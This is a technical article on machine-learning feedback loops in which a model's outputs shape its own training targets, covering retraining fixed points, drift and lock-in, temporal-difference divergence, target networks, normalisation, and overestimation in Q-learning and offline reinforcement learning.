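# Feedback loops in which a learned predictor generates its own training targets

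## When a predictor supplies its own training targets

A feedback loop arises in machine learning when a predictor's outputs help make the targets for its next round of training. A predictor is any model that turns an input into an estimate, such as a photograph into a label, a loan application into a risk of default, or the opening of a sentence into its next word. The training target is the value, label or reward that training pushes the predictor to match or obtain. These loops occur in game-playing programs, language models, recommender systems and crime forecasting. Developers create some of them deliberately because a model produces targets far more cheaply than people do. Others arise because a model in use changes the records its successor will learn from.

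In ordinary supervised learning, the labels exist before the model does. For example, people might first label ten thousand photographs "cat" or "dog". Training then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make a loss function small. A loss function takes a prediction and its target and returns a number that is larger the further apart they are. A common choice is the squared difference. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes the ordinary task as minimising the average loss over one fixed distribution of data. In that setting, a bad prediction increases the loss but cannot change the label on the next photograph.

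Reinforcement learning works without a list of correct answers. In Murphy's formulation (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), an agent acts in an environment, the environment responds, and training aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action based on its current state. In a chess program the policy maps a position to a move, and in a language model it maps the text so far to the next word. Since nobody supplies the correct action, training needs a substitute for it, often another estimate from the same system.

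### Three routes from a prediction to a target

The shortest route from a prediction to a training target stays inside the training program, where the model computes the target itself. For example, an image classifier can label unlabelled photographs, and training then treats these pseudo-labels as true. In reinforcement learning, a learned estimate can form part of the target for another estimate, a practice called bootstrapping. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) has a category for language-model methods in which the model generates its own training data, rewards or teacher signal. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes loops from one-time generation by whether the process repeats. A loop needs the updated model to produce the next batch of data. Self-Instruct, for example, is not a loop, because a fixed model generates and filters examples once,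 before a single round of training.

A model's output can also enter later training data without anyone intending it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the known errors of AI-text detectors. By August 2026, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. The figure does not give the machine-written share of any actual training set, because it counts pages rather than words and developers filter what they crawl. Much of the machine-written text a developer crawls will come from other companies' models, so the loop may run through several models before it returns to the first.

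A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road jams. A lender that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. In other cases, the prediction affects only which outcomes are recorded. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of hiring algorithms that learn only about the people the firm hired and policing systems that register crime only where officers patrol. Under the paper's classification, there is no such loop if the same data would have been recorded whatever the decision, however often the model is retrained.

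### The retraining map

All three routes fit one description. A retraining map is the rule that takes the current predictor to the next one, through the targets that the current one helped to make. The simplest version shrinks the predictor to a single number f:

f(next) = s + b f(now)

The outside signal s is the part of the target that does not depend on the predictor, such as a real reward, a human label or a proof checker's result. The feedback strength b is how much the next target changes when the current prediction changes by one unit. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, derives this rule for squared loss and illustrates it with a video platform that predicts watch time. A video's quality contributes s. The platform also displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which adds watch time b f, in proportion to the prediction f. With unlimited data, the prediction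 that minimises squared loss is the average outcome, so each retraining produces a new prediction of exactly s + b f.

A fixed point is a predictor that retraining returns unchanged. Call it F. Then F = s + bF, so F = s/(1 − b), provided that b is not 1. Subtracting this equation from the map gives

f(next) − F = b (f(now) − F)

Each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by b, so after t rounds the distance is bᵗ times its starting value. With s = 1 and a start at 0, four values of b produce different sequences.

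| b | Predictions in rounds 1 to 5 | Fixed point | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 | 2 | settles from below |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63, 0.69 | 0.67 | settles, alternately too high and too low |
| 1.2 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, 7.44 | −5 | diverges |
| −1.5 | 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63, 3.44 | 0.4 | diverges in widening swings |

When b lies strictly between −1 and 1, the map is a contraction. Each round brings any two predictors closer by at least a fixed factor, so the starting point stops mattering. Outside that range the predictor diverges, meaning its errors grow each round without limit. At b = 1.2 there is still a fixed point at −5, but every round moves the predictor further from it.

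The sign of b separates self-fulfilling predictions, like the watch times, from self-defeating ones, like the traffic forecast. Stability depends instead on whether the size of b exceeds one. Pagan and colleagues warn that negative feedback can be unstable, as the last row shows. They also write that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems, but that is too strong for a map of this kind, which settles when b = 0.5.

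A real model has many outputs that can influence one another, so b becomes a matrix. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) studied several models that retrain at once on data they all affect. They proved that the same threshold of one applies to the matrix's spectral radius, which is its largest long-run amplification factor. Below one, the models converge geometrically to a unique fixed point from any start. Above one, the paper constructs cases in which no decentralised learning rule avoids growing losses. The convergence guarantee requires each model's loss to have a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks generally lack. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on big predictions restores convergence even when b is above one.

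### Frozen targets

When a model computes its own target, the loss depends on the parameters through both the prediction and the target, so an update could shrink the gap between them by moving either. Most methods use a frozen target, which the update treats as a constant even though the model produced it. *AdamO* (2026), a paper on an optimiser for reinforcement learning from stored data, counts freezing the target as part of the algorithm's definition, not as a programming detail.

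Freezing the target can make a loop diverge that would otherwise settle, as the one-number map shows with s = 1 and b = 1.2. A prediction f then has the target 1 + 1.2f. If each update treats the target as fixed, a prediction that starts at 0 rises towards 1, but the target then rises by more than the prediction did, so the gap widens and both grow without limit. If the update can also move the target, it minimises (f − 1 − 1.2f)², and small downhill steps lead to the only minimum, at f = −5. Engineers still freeze targets, partly because an update that moves both sides can end in a degenerate solution, a predictor that satisfies its own targets but is useless, such as one that gives the same output for every input.

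A common refinement computes the target from an older copy of the model. The target then stays fixed until the program refreshes the copy, when it jumps, as Bista (2026) explains in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If training fits each frozen target completely before the refresh, the result is exactly the retraining map, so the older copy cannot help when b = 1.2. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a similar result for a linear method, in which delayed copies steady the path of the updates but do not change where it ends.

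Moving the copy only part of the way to the new predictor at each refresh helps against overshoot. At b = −1.5, a copy that moves halfway each time passes through 0.5, 0.375 and 0.406 and settles at 0.4. With the same averaging at b = 1.2, the copy still diverges, but more slowly.

### Drift, and loops that are stable but wrong

When s = 0 and b = 1, the map becomes f(next) = f(now). Every value is then a fixed point, so the predictor keeps whatever error it started with, if any. Hardt finds that a language model retrained only on its own output likewise stays the same, given unlimited samples. A lender that rejects every applicant of some type is also in this position. It gets no repayment records for them, so an overly pessimistic estimate stays that way. An overly optimistic estimate leads to loans, which soon give the lender repayment records to test it against.

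Real training sets are finite, so sampling adds a small random error each round. At b = 1, nothing corrects these errors, and they accumulate. If they are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictor is typically about 1 away from its start after 100 rounds and about 2 away after 400. This gradual, uncorrected movement away from the truth is called drift. At b = 0.9, with an outside signal, each round also shrinks the old errors by a tenth, so the same sampling errors produce a spread of only about 0.23 around the fixed point, however long the loop runs.

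Li, Sun and Deng (2026) argue in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* that processing data cannot add information about its source, so a model that trains only on its own output can keep or lose information about the task but not gain any. It may still get better at using the information it has. The paper describes a judge model that graded whether answers met a user's requirements and was repeatedly retrained on its own past verdicts. The answers stayed the same throughout, yet the acceptance rate fell in every iteration until the judge rejected nearly everything. Random noise would have moved the rate in both directions, so the steady decline suggests a small bias of the same sign in each round. At b = 1, such a bias adds up in proportion to the number of rounds. A fixed rubric or a separate judge could have stopped the decline, but only if it did not change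 along with the model.

An outside signal determines where the loop settles, so an error in the signal can make it settle on the wrong value. If the signal s carries a constant error e, the loop settles at (s + e)/(1 − b), which is off by e/(1 − b). This is twice the signal's error at b = 0.5 and ten times at b = 0.9. With s = 1 and b = 0.9, for example, the loop should settle at 10, but a faulty sensor that reads 1.1 moves it to 11. Stronger feedback also makes the error build more slowly. In this example, the prediction is off by 0.1 after one round, about 0.65 after ten and almost 1 after fifty, so a check after the first retraining would reveal only a tenth of the eventual error.

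The effect of a bias on the fixed point depends on where it enters the loop. Suppose each training set is one-tenth fresh data and nine-tenths model output. Then s is a tenth of the true value, b is 0.9, and the fixed point is the true value. A bias of e in the fresh data adds only e/10 to s, which shifts the fixed point by e. If the fitting procedure instead adds a bias of e to the model each round, s increases by the full e and the fixed point shifts by 10e.

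### Several fixed points

A straight-line map has a single fixed point unless b is 1. A curved map, in which a prediction's effect depends on the prediction's size, can have several. Near each fixed point, the slope of the curve takes the place of b. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) apply a many-model version of this slope test to generative models that train on one another's output. Their guarantee covers only starting points close to a fixed point, and they assume that one exists.

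Curvature can stop runaway growth, since a probability that feedback drives upward cannot exceed 1. It can also make the outcome depend on the starting point. In a simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a platform recommends an item to users whose predicted interest exceeds one half, and each user's interest then shifts towards what the platform showed. Suppose interest moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after a recommendation and towards 0 otherwise. A user who starts at 0.51 moves to 0.559 and eventually approaches 1, while one who starts at 0.49 moves to 0.441 and eventually approaches 0. Both end states are stable, because on either side of the threshold each update multiplies the distance to the end state by 0.9. Rewarding a language model for agreeing with its own majority answer works similarly, since whichever answer leads at the start earns the reward and becomes more common.

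Entrenchment occurs when an early error becomes stable because the loop keeps producing targets that confirm it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this with a group of people who each take noisy measurements of a quantity and consult an AI adviser. The adviser learns from their beliefs, and they treat its answer as independent evidence, so everyone counts the same observations repeatedly. The feedback strength is the number of people multiplied by their trust in the adviser and by the adviser's trust in them. With a hundred people, it exceeds one when trust is just over 0.1 each way. In simulations, beliefs approached the truth at a feedback strength of 0.9 but settled on a false value in all 15 runs at 1.1.

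The model assumes that nobody corrects for the double counting, and Qiu and colleagues list fact-checking among the forces that counteract it. Unlike in the runaway in the table, confidence here grows without bound while the belief stops changing. Accurate measurements keep arriving, but their total weight grows at a steady rate while the weight of the recycled evidence compounds.

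## Value estimates trained on later value estimates

The next reward is often a poor guide to how well an agent is doing. A chess player may give up a pawn now and win the game forty moves later. Many reinforcement-learning programs therefore estimate a value for each state, or situation the agent can be in, such as a board position. A state's value under a policy is the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away adds about 0.37 to the current state's value.

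A program could learn values without any loop by playing to the end, adding up the rewards and using the total as the training target. Such totals arrive late, and they vary a lot because every chance event along the way affects them. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, needs only one step. The agent moves, collects a reward r, and looks up its own estimate V for the state it has reached:

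target = r + γ V(next state)

V(state) ← V(state) + α (target − V(state))

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. Suppose the current state has an estimate of 5, the reward is 1 and the next state has an estimate of 6. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 6.4 and the estimate rises from 5 to 5.14.

### Why a table of values settles

If the program keeps a table with a separate entry for each state, an exact update replaces every entry with its expected target, averaged over the possible rewards and next states. Consider two tables that differ by at most D in any state. The expected rewards are the same for both, so they cancel when one table's targets are subtracted from the other's. The difference between the targets is then γ times an average of differences between the tables' entries, each at most D, so the updated tables differ by at most γD. The exact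 update is therefore a contraction with factor γ, and its only fixed point is the table of true values. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives essentially this proof for an update with a softened maximum over actions.

The discount γ is the feedback strength of this loop, and the rewards are its outside signal. A state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and leads back to itself follows the one-number map with s = 1 and b = γ, so its value is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. If every reward is zero, the only fixed point is zero everywhere, and estimates that start too high shrink toward it. At γ = 0.99, halving the error can take 69 exact updates. Each update also carries the effect of a reward back by only one state. In a corridor of ten rooms with a reward at the exit and all estimates starting at zero, the estimate for the entrance is still zero after nine updates.

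Programs usually update one state at a time from sampled steps. If the values are stored in a table, sampling makes the estimates noisy but does not make them diverge, even if the program visits some states much more often than others.

### Two states and one weight

Chess has too many positions to store a value for each in a table. Programs instead compute values from shared weights, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for others. This sharing can destroy the contraction, as an example from a 1997 paper by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy shows. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, and every reward is zero. A single weight w gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w, so setting w = 0 gives both states their correct value of zero.

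Let γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. An update at state 1 has the target 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w and the prediction w, so the gap is 0.98w. Raising w by one unit raises this prediction by one unit, and the update is

w ← w + 0.1 × 0.98w = 1.098w

The prediction has moved towards its target, but the value of state 2 has risen by twice as much, so the next target is further away than the last. Starting from w = 1, the weight passes 100 after 50 updates and 11,000 after 100.

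At state 2 the target is again 1.98w, but the prediction is 2w, so the gap is −0.02w. A unit of w moves this prediction by two units, which doubles the size of the correction:

w ← w + 0.1 × 2 × (−0.02w) = 0.996w

So a visit to state 1 raises w by 9.8 per cent, while a visit to state 2 lowers it by 0.4 per cent. If the program makes n visits to state 2 for each visit to state 1, the average update has the sign of (0.98 − 0.04n)w, so the weight shrinks only if n is above 24.5. (At a step size of 0.1, 24 visits are just enough because the changes compound.) *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) points out that even equal numbers of visits produce divergence if the discount is high enough. In this example, that happens when γ is above 5/6.

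An agent acting in this environment sees state 1 once and state 2 at every step afterwards, so it soon makes its 25 visits and w goes to zero. Problems arise when the data are gathered in some other way, such as from a log in which 99 per cent of the records start from state 1, as in Kang's version of the example.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved more generally that temporal-difference learning converges under mild conditions if the value estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features and the data come from the policy being evaluated. They measured the distance between two value functions by their average squared difference, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. Taking another step under the policy leaves these frequencies unchanged, so an error at the next state has the same weight in the targets as in the fit, and the discount shrinks the distance by a factor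 of γ. A least-squares fit with the same weights cannot increase the distance, so the whole update is still a contraction. If the data come from another source, an error at a rarely sampled state can affect many targets while having little weight in the fit.

Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample has the same imbalance on a larger scale. The version in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook has seven states, eight weights and no rewards. The policy being evaluated always moves to the seventh state and stays there, but the training data include all seven states equally often. One shared weight counts once in the value of each of the first six states and twice in the value of the seventh. Updates to the first six states therefore raise the shared weight, much as updates to state 1 did above, and there are too few updates to the seventh to bring it back down. The weights grow without limit,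 even though some settings of the weights give every state its true value of zero.

### The deadly triad in Atari games

Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation (computing values from shared weights), bootstrapping, and off-policy learning (learning about one policy from another policy's data) the deadly triad, because together they can make value estimates diverge. For linear estimates, removing any one of the three prevents this kind of divergence. A table stores each state's value separately, full reward totals contain no estimates, and the policy's own data include states in the right proportions. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) shows that the curvature of a nonlinear network can also destabilise the updates, even with data from the right policy.

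Yet the deep Q-network (DQN) combined all three ingredients and learned to play many Atari games from screen images. DQN estimates a value for each action in a state, and its targets use the highest action value in the next state. It trains on a replay buffer, a store of past steps that older versions of its policy produced. To find how often and why such a system diverges, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN in 336 configurations on each of 57 games, three times each, for a total of more than 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames each. Each reward lay between −1 and 1 and the discount was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in size. The researchers called it soft divergence when an estimate exceeded that limit.

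Soft divergence occurred in 61 per cent of the runs that used the plain Q-learning target, which the network computes from its current weights. No run in the whole experiment produced an overflow, the researchers' sign of unbounded growth. Estimates often climbed past a million but typically fell back below 100 later.

The overflow test is weaker evidence than it sounds because the runs used Adam, an optimiser that scales each step by the recent size of the gradient. A weight therefore moves by roughly the step size of 0.0001 per update, however large the error is. Growth at that pace probably could not overflow in the 1.2 million or so updates of a run. The recoveries are better evidence that deep networks differ from the textbook examples. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced a recovery in the two-state example by adding a learnable number u, so that the states have the values w(1 + u)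 and w(2 + u). The values first seem to diverge, then converge to zero.

For plain Q-learning, three choices changed the share of runs with soft divergence:

| Choice | Change | Share with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of real reward before bootstrapping | 1 to 10 | 94% to 21% |
| Sampling that favours steps with large errors | none to strongest | 52% to 77% |
| Size of the network | small to larger | 53% to 67% |

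Longer stretches of real reward help because they weaken the feedback. A target with ten rewards multiplies the later estimate by 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90, while a one-step target multiplies it by 0.99. Longer stretches help less in the two-state example than in most games. With updates at state 1 only, ten-step targets still multiply w by 1.081 at each update, and w stops growing only once targets reach 69 steps.

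Sampling that favours large errors makes the data more off-policy, so the second result agrees with the theory, but the effect of network size does not. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to behave more like tables, with updates to one state having less unwanted effect on others. Instead, larger networks were less stable under plain Q-learning, although they also scored higher.

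The source of the bootstrap value also affected how often soft divergence occurred. A variant that corrected for the overestimation caused by taking a maximum, but took its values from the current network, had soft divergence in 33 per cent of runs. Double Q-learning, which applies a similar correction but takes its values from an older copy of the network, stayed at about 10 per cent across network sizes.

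Agents with impossible value estimates usually played poorly, though some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, presumably because the estimates still ranked the actions roughly correctly. The best configuration used the plain Q-learning target with ten-step rewards, a large network and uniform sampling. A separate copy of the network was evidently not essential to good scores once each target contained enough real reward.

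### What a target network does

The older copy that keeps the targets fixed between refreshes is called a target network. At each update, DQN draws a batch of past steps from the replay buffer and computes each target from the reward and the copy's highest action value in the next state. It then adjusts only the main network, moving its estimates slightly towards these targets.

Van Hasselt and colleagues updated the main network every four moves and refreshed the copy every 2,500, so each copy was used for 625 updates. Many later programs instead move the copy a small fraction of the way towards the main network at every update. Some image models also use a copy that changes slowly this way.

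In the two-state example, let c be the copy's weight. Every target is now 1.98c and stays put. If the data contain n visits to state 2 for each visit to state 1, the best fit to the targets is

w = 1.98c (1 + 2n)/(1 + 4n)

The multiplier of c is the feedback strength per refresh. It is 1.98 with no visits to state 2 and about 1.19 with equal visits, and it falls below 1 only when n exceeds 24.5, the same threshold as before. The copy therefore slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it. Over 625 updates at state 1, direct bootstrapping multiplies w by about 10²⁵, while using a copy refreshed once multiplies it by 1.98.

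With richer features, a slowly moving copy of the main network can prevent divergence. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, ran linear methods on Baird's counterexample 30 times, and the estimates converged with such a copy and diverged without one. The reason is clear in the textbook version, where eight weights can give the seven states any seven values. If the main network fits each frozen target fully, this is equivalent to an exact table update, which is a contraction. The two-state example has only one weight for two states, so its best fit to the targets can be worse than the estimate it replaces.

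Zhang and colleagues also proved convergence for linear methods with a target network, including a form of Q-learning whose data-gathering policy changes as it learns. The proof has several conditions:

- The loss includes a penalty on large weights.
- The features are small relative to that penalty.
- The copy moves ever more slowly compared with the main weights.
- The program pulls the copy back whenever its weights leave a large fixed region.
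- The data keep covering all states and actions.

Much of the stability comes from the penalty. If each update at state 1 also subtracts αηw, where η is the strength of the penalty, w shrinks only when η exceeds 0.98, with or without a copy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough penalty is enough by itself when evaluating a fixed policy. Their proof for Q-learning, where the best next action can switch as the weights change, requires the copy.

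Such a penalty also moves the fixed point. For a single state with a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.1 halves the estimate from 10 to 5. But an unpenalised fixed point can be badly wrong when the data come from another policy. In a two-state test with features that could almost represent the true values, Zhang and colleagues found that the error of the unpenalised fixed point grew without limit as one state's share of the data approached about 0.71. A penalty of 0.02 prevented this, but 0.01 did not.

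Target networks also double the memory that the value networks occupy, and they delay the spread of new information until each refresh. In *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) keep the target network but concentrate training on steps where it closely agrees with the main network. This raised the median peak score on ten Atari games by 38 per cent and added less than 4 per cent to the running time.

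### Normalisation in place of a copy

Other researchers have tried to remove the target network by controlling the size of the main network's internal signals. Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, takes the outputs of one layer for a single input, subtracts their mean and divides by their spread. Batch normalisation does this for each unit separately, using the mean and spread over a batch of inputs. *CrossNorm* (Bhatt, Argus and colleagues, 2019) tested a standard method on four simulated movement tasks. Without its target network, the method learned nothing on any of them. Adding LayerNorm made training stable without the target network, but the method performed worse on average than the version that kept one.

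Gallici and colleagues later explained how LayerNorm can help. If a small change to the last layer's weights changes the current state's value by p and the next state's value by q, the update tends to amplify that change when the average of γpq − p² is positive. In the two-state example, p is 1 and q is 2, so the expression equals 0.98, the number that drove w upwards. For a given q, the expression is largest at p = γq/2, where it equals γ²q²/4.

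LayerNorm keeps q to at most 1 for a weight change of length 1, provided that the activation function after it does not enlarge differences between its inputs. The amplification then cannot exceed about 0.245 at γ = 0.99, whatever data the program trains on, and a penalty on the last layer's weights slightly stronger than that outweighs it. Without this limit on q, a next state with q = 10 could produce an amplification of 24.5, so no single penalty would be safe for every problem.

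The full theorem also covers the earlier layers and the network's curvature, whose effects fade as the normalised layer gets wider. It guarantees that some finite width is enough but does not give that width. Gallici and colleagues needed the penalty only for Baird's counterexample, where LayerNorm contributed most of the stability. They used LayerNorm alone in all their other tests, so the proof does not strictly cover the networks that performed well.

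The PQN algorithm has neither a target network nor a large replay buffer. It plays many copies of a game in parallel and trains on the fresh data. On the full set of 57 Atari games, it matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more complex descendant of DQN, in roughly a fiftieth of the training time, though it needed more frames of play. Normalisation only partly explains this result. PQN's targets also blend rewards over several steps, and it did much worse with one-step targets.

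Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) test the copy itself more cleanly in *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning*. They added LayerNorm to DQN and trained it on 15 Atari games, with and without a target network. Removing the target network reduced the average score during training by 10 per cent. They then kept an old copy of only the last layer, a tiny part of the network, and shared the other layers with the current network. They also added nine output layers, each of which learned from the one before, so that a reward could spread back through several steps of bootstrapping at once. This version scored 6 per cent higher than the one with a full target network and needed little extra memory.

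The results for batch normalisation are more confusing. Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues (2024) used it in *CrossQ* to remove target networks, but Vincent and colleagues found that it hurt DQN, and Gallici and colleagues found that it could hurt PQN. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to a software default. When a network computes targets or chooses actions, software often normalises with running averages from earlier training. In reinforcement learning the network and its data keep changing, so those averages may no longer fit the current signals.

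Palenicek and colleagues tested this on 26 Atari games with C51, a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns. Batch normalisation cut the average score over training to 48 per cent of the unnormalised version's when it used running averages, but raised it to 154 per cent when it used averages from the current batch. C51 kept its target network throughout, so this experiment does not show that batch normalisation can replace one.

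PQN doesn't use a copy, and the same change made a failing method competitive there. After 400 million frames, batch normalisation had an aggregate score of 4.59, compared with 4.14 for LayerNorm. With a different loss function, both scored about 4.67, so the choice between them may matter less than computing either one correctly.

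## Q-learning and the overestimation of action values

A state's value does not tell an agent what to do unless the agent also knows where each action leads. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, therefore estimates a value for every action in every state. This action value, Q(state, action), is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. For a step that earns a reward r, the training target is

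target = r + γ max Q(next state, a)

where the maximum runs over every action a available in the next state. Since the target assumes the best next action, whatever the agent actually did next, Q-learning can learn good play from records of mediocre play.

Taking the maximum over estimated action values introduces an upward bias, called maximisation bias. Suppose the next state offers ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, because the maximum selects the action with the most positive error. With two actions, the bias would be 0.56. It almost disappears if one action is far better than the rest, because the maximum then nearly always selects that action, and its errors average out.

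Bootstrapping carries the bias back to earlier states. Suppose such states form a chain in which all rewards are zero, all ten actions lead to the next state, and the fit at each state adds fresh errors of the same size. At γ = 0.99, the targets one step before the last state average 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52. Taking the maximum there adds another 1.54, so the average maximum is 3.06. It rises to 4.57 two steps back, 6.06 three steps back and about 98 a hundred steps back. The bias again follows the one-number map, with 1.54 in place of s and b = 0.99, so it approaches 154 in a long chain.

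The excess varies between actions, depending on how many choices follow and how uncertain their values are. In this example, an action that leads to a state with ten choices looks about 0.96 better than an equally good action that leads to a state with two. An equal excess on every action would do no harm, since the agent only compares actions.

Function approximation can cause overestimation even when rewards are not random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) took ten equally good actions and fitted a curve to each action's exact values at a few states. At almost every state, the highest of the ten curves was above the true value. More flexible curves matched every sampled value but overestimated more between the sampled states.

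### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and updates one of them, chosen at random, after each step. To update Q₁, it finds the next action with the highest Q₁ value and uses that action's Q₂ value in the target. In the ten-action example, this still selects the action with the largest positive error in Q₁, but the Q₂ error for that action is independent and averages zero, so the target is correct on average.

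When the actions differ in value, this method underestimates the highest value. Suppose two actions have true values of 1 and 0, with the same errors as before. With one estimate per action, the higher estimate averages 1.20, which is 0.20 too high. With two sets of estimates, Q₁ selects the worse action 24 per cent of the time, so the value from Q₂ averages 0.76, which is 0.24 too low.

Van Hasselt and colleagues built a version for Atari games that needs less computation, Double DQN, in which the current network chooses the action and the target network estimates its value. They trained it for 200 million frames per game and compared the networks' estimates with the discounted rewards that the trained policies collected. The original DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, but by very different amounts. In Pong the overestimation was slight, and DQN still played perfectly. In Asterix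 and Wizard of Wor the overestimation was extreme, and scores fell as the estimates rose. In the games plotted, Double DQN's estimates ended much closer to the rewards it achieved.

Its scores were usually higher too, but not always. On the scale below, 0 is random play and 100 is a human tester.

| Game | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 49 games | 94 | 115 |
| Asterix | 70 | 180 |
| Wizard of Wor | 67 | 111 |
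| Pong | 132 | 139 |
| Centipede | 63 | 21 |

Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that overestimation, rather than the deadly triad, caused the instability in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, because the instability disappeared when they changed only the target. The larger Atari experiment of 2018 suggests more than one cause, because a third of the runs still produced impossible values when the maximum was corrected without using an older copy of the network.

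An older copy of a network shares many of the network's errors, so it is a poor independent check on the network's estimates. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in all of 57 Atari games except Montezuma's Revenge. They trained two sets of action values on different batches of experience, with each set used to evaluate the other's choices. This reduced overestimation in 42 games, improved scores in 47 and raised the aggregate score by 31 per cent. Two fully separate networks reduced the estimates further, often to below the true values, but raised the aggregate score by only 23 per cent. Giving each of these networks its own store of experience lowered the estimates again and substantially hurt play. Reducing bias evidently does not always improve play, since sharing layers and data also helps a network learn.

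### Actions that the data never contain

An agent that keeps acting can correct many of its overestimates. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, receives less reward than it predicted and lowers the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning, in which a program trains on a fixed set of records, lacks this correction.

Suppose the records for some state contain only action A, and the network has correctly learned that A is worth 5. The network also outputs a value for action B, which no record contains. If that value is 20, the target for the step leading to this state is r + 19.8, even if B is worthless. No update compares B's value with a reward, because that value appears only inside other targets. B's value can still change, since B shares weights with recorded actions, and the loop can then diverge as in the two-state example.

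Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, tested this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents used the same learning algorithm and the same growing store of experience, but only one of them acted to produce that experience. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the acting agent stayed stable. Training on a million steps of varied, noisy experience did not solve the problem. When an agent trained on a million steps from an expert, its policy soon shifted to actions that the expert never took, its value estimates rapidly diverged, and it failed to learn.

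More records of the same kind do not help. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained a standard method on expert records for a simulated runner. However many records it had, its value estimates became huge while its actual returns were negative. More data should reduce ordinary overfitting, but more expert records still contain only expert actions. Standard methods often did well on records of random behaviour, which supports this explanation because those records contain every kind of action. The problem also arises when there are few possible actions. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), standard methods trained on fixed Atari data did worse than the policy that collected it.

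### Restricting actions or lowering their values

One remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) by Fujimoto and colleagues, keeps unfamiliar actions out of the maximum. It first trains a generative model to propose actions like those recorded in a given state. A second network adjusts each proposal slightly, and BCQ chooses the one to which the value network assigns the highest value. BCQ imitates the data if it uses one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if proposals and adjustments are unlimited.

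Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, under three conditions, restricting the maximum to recorded actions gives a policy at least as good as the one that collected the data. The values must be stored in a table, the environment must have no randomness, and the records must form unbroken sequences. In their robot tests, BCQ matched or beat the collecting policy on every task. One of the collecting policies had chosen 30 per cent of its actions at random.

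Staying close to the data limits performance when the data are poor. Kumar and colleagues found that BCQ did badly on random records because it tended to copy how often each action occurred. Their own method, BEAR, restricts the learned policy to actions that are reasonably likely in the records but doesn't limit how often it chooses them. On a million steps from a half-trained policy, BEAR beat both BCQ and an unrestricted method by wide margins. It also learned from random and expert records, although its performance sometimes declined in long runs.

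Conservative Q-learning (CQL), described in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), lowers values instead of forbidding actions. It adds a penalty to the loss that lowers the values of actions the learned policy favours and raises the values of recorded actions. An exact fit changes an action's target by −α(p/d − 1), where α is the strength of the penalty, p is the action's probability under the policy, and d is its share of the records in that state.

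For example, suppose action A makes up 90 per cent of the records and B 10 per cent, while the policy takes each half the time. At α = 0.1, the target for A rises by 0.04 and the target for B falls by 0.4, so the policy's average value falls by about 0.18. Bootstrapping accumulates this underestimation just as it accumulates overestimation, so if every state is like this one, the policy's value ends up about 18 too low at γ = 0.99.

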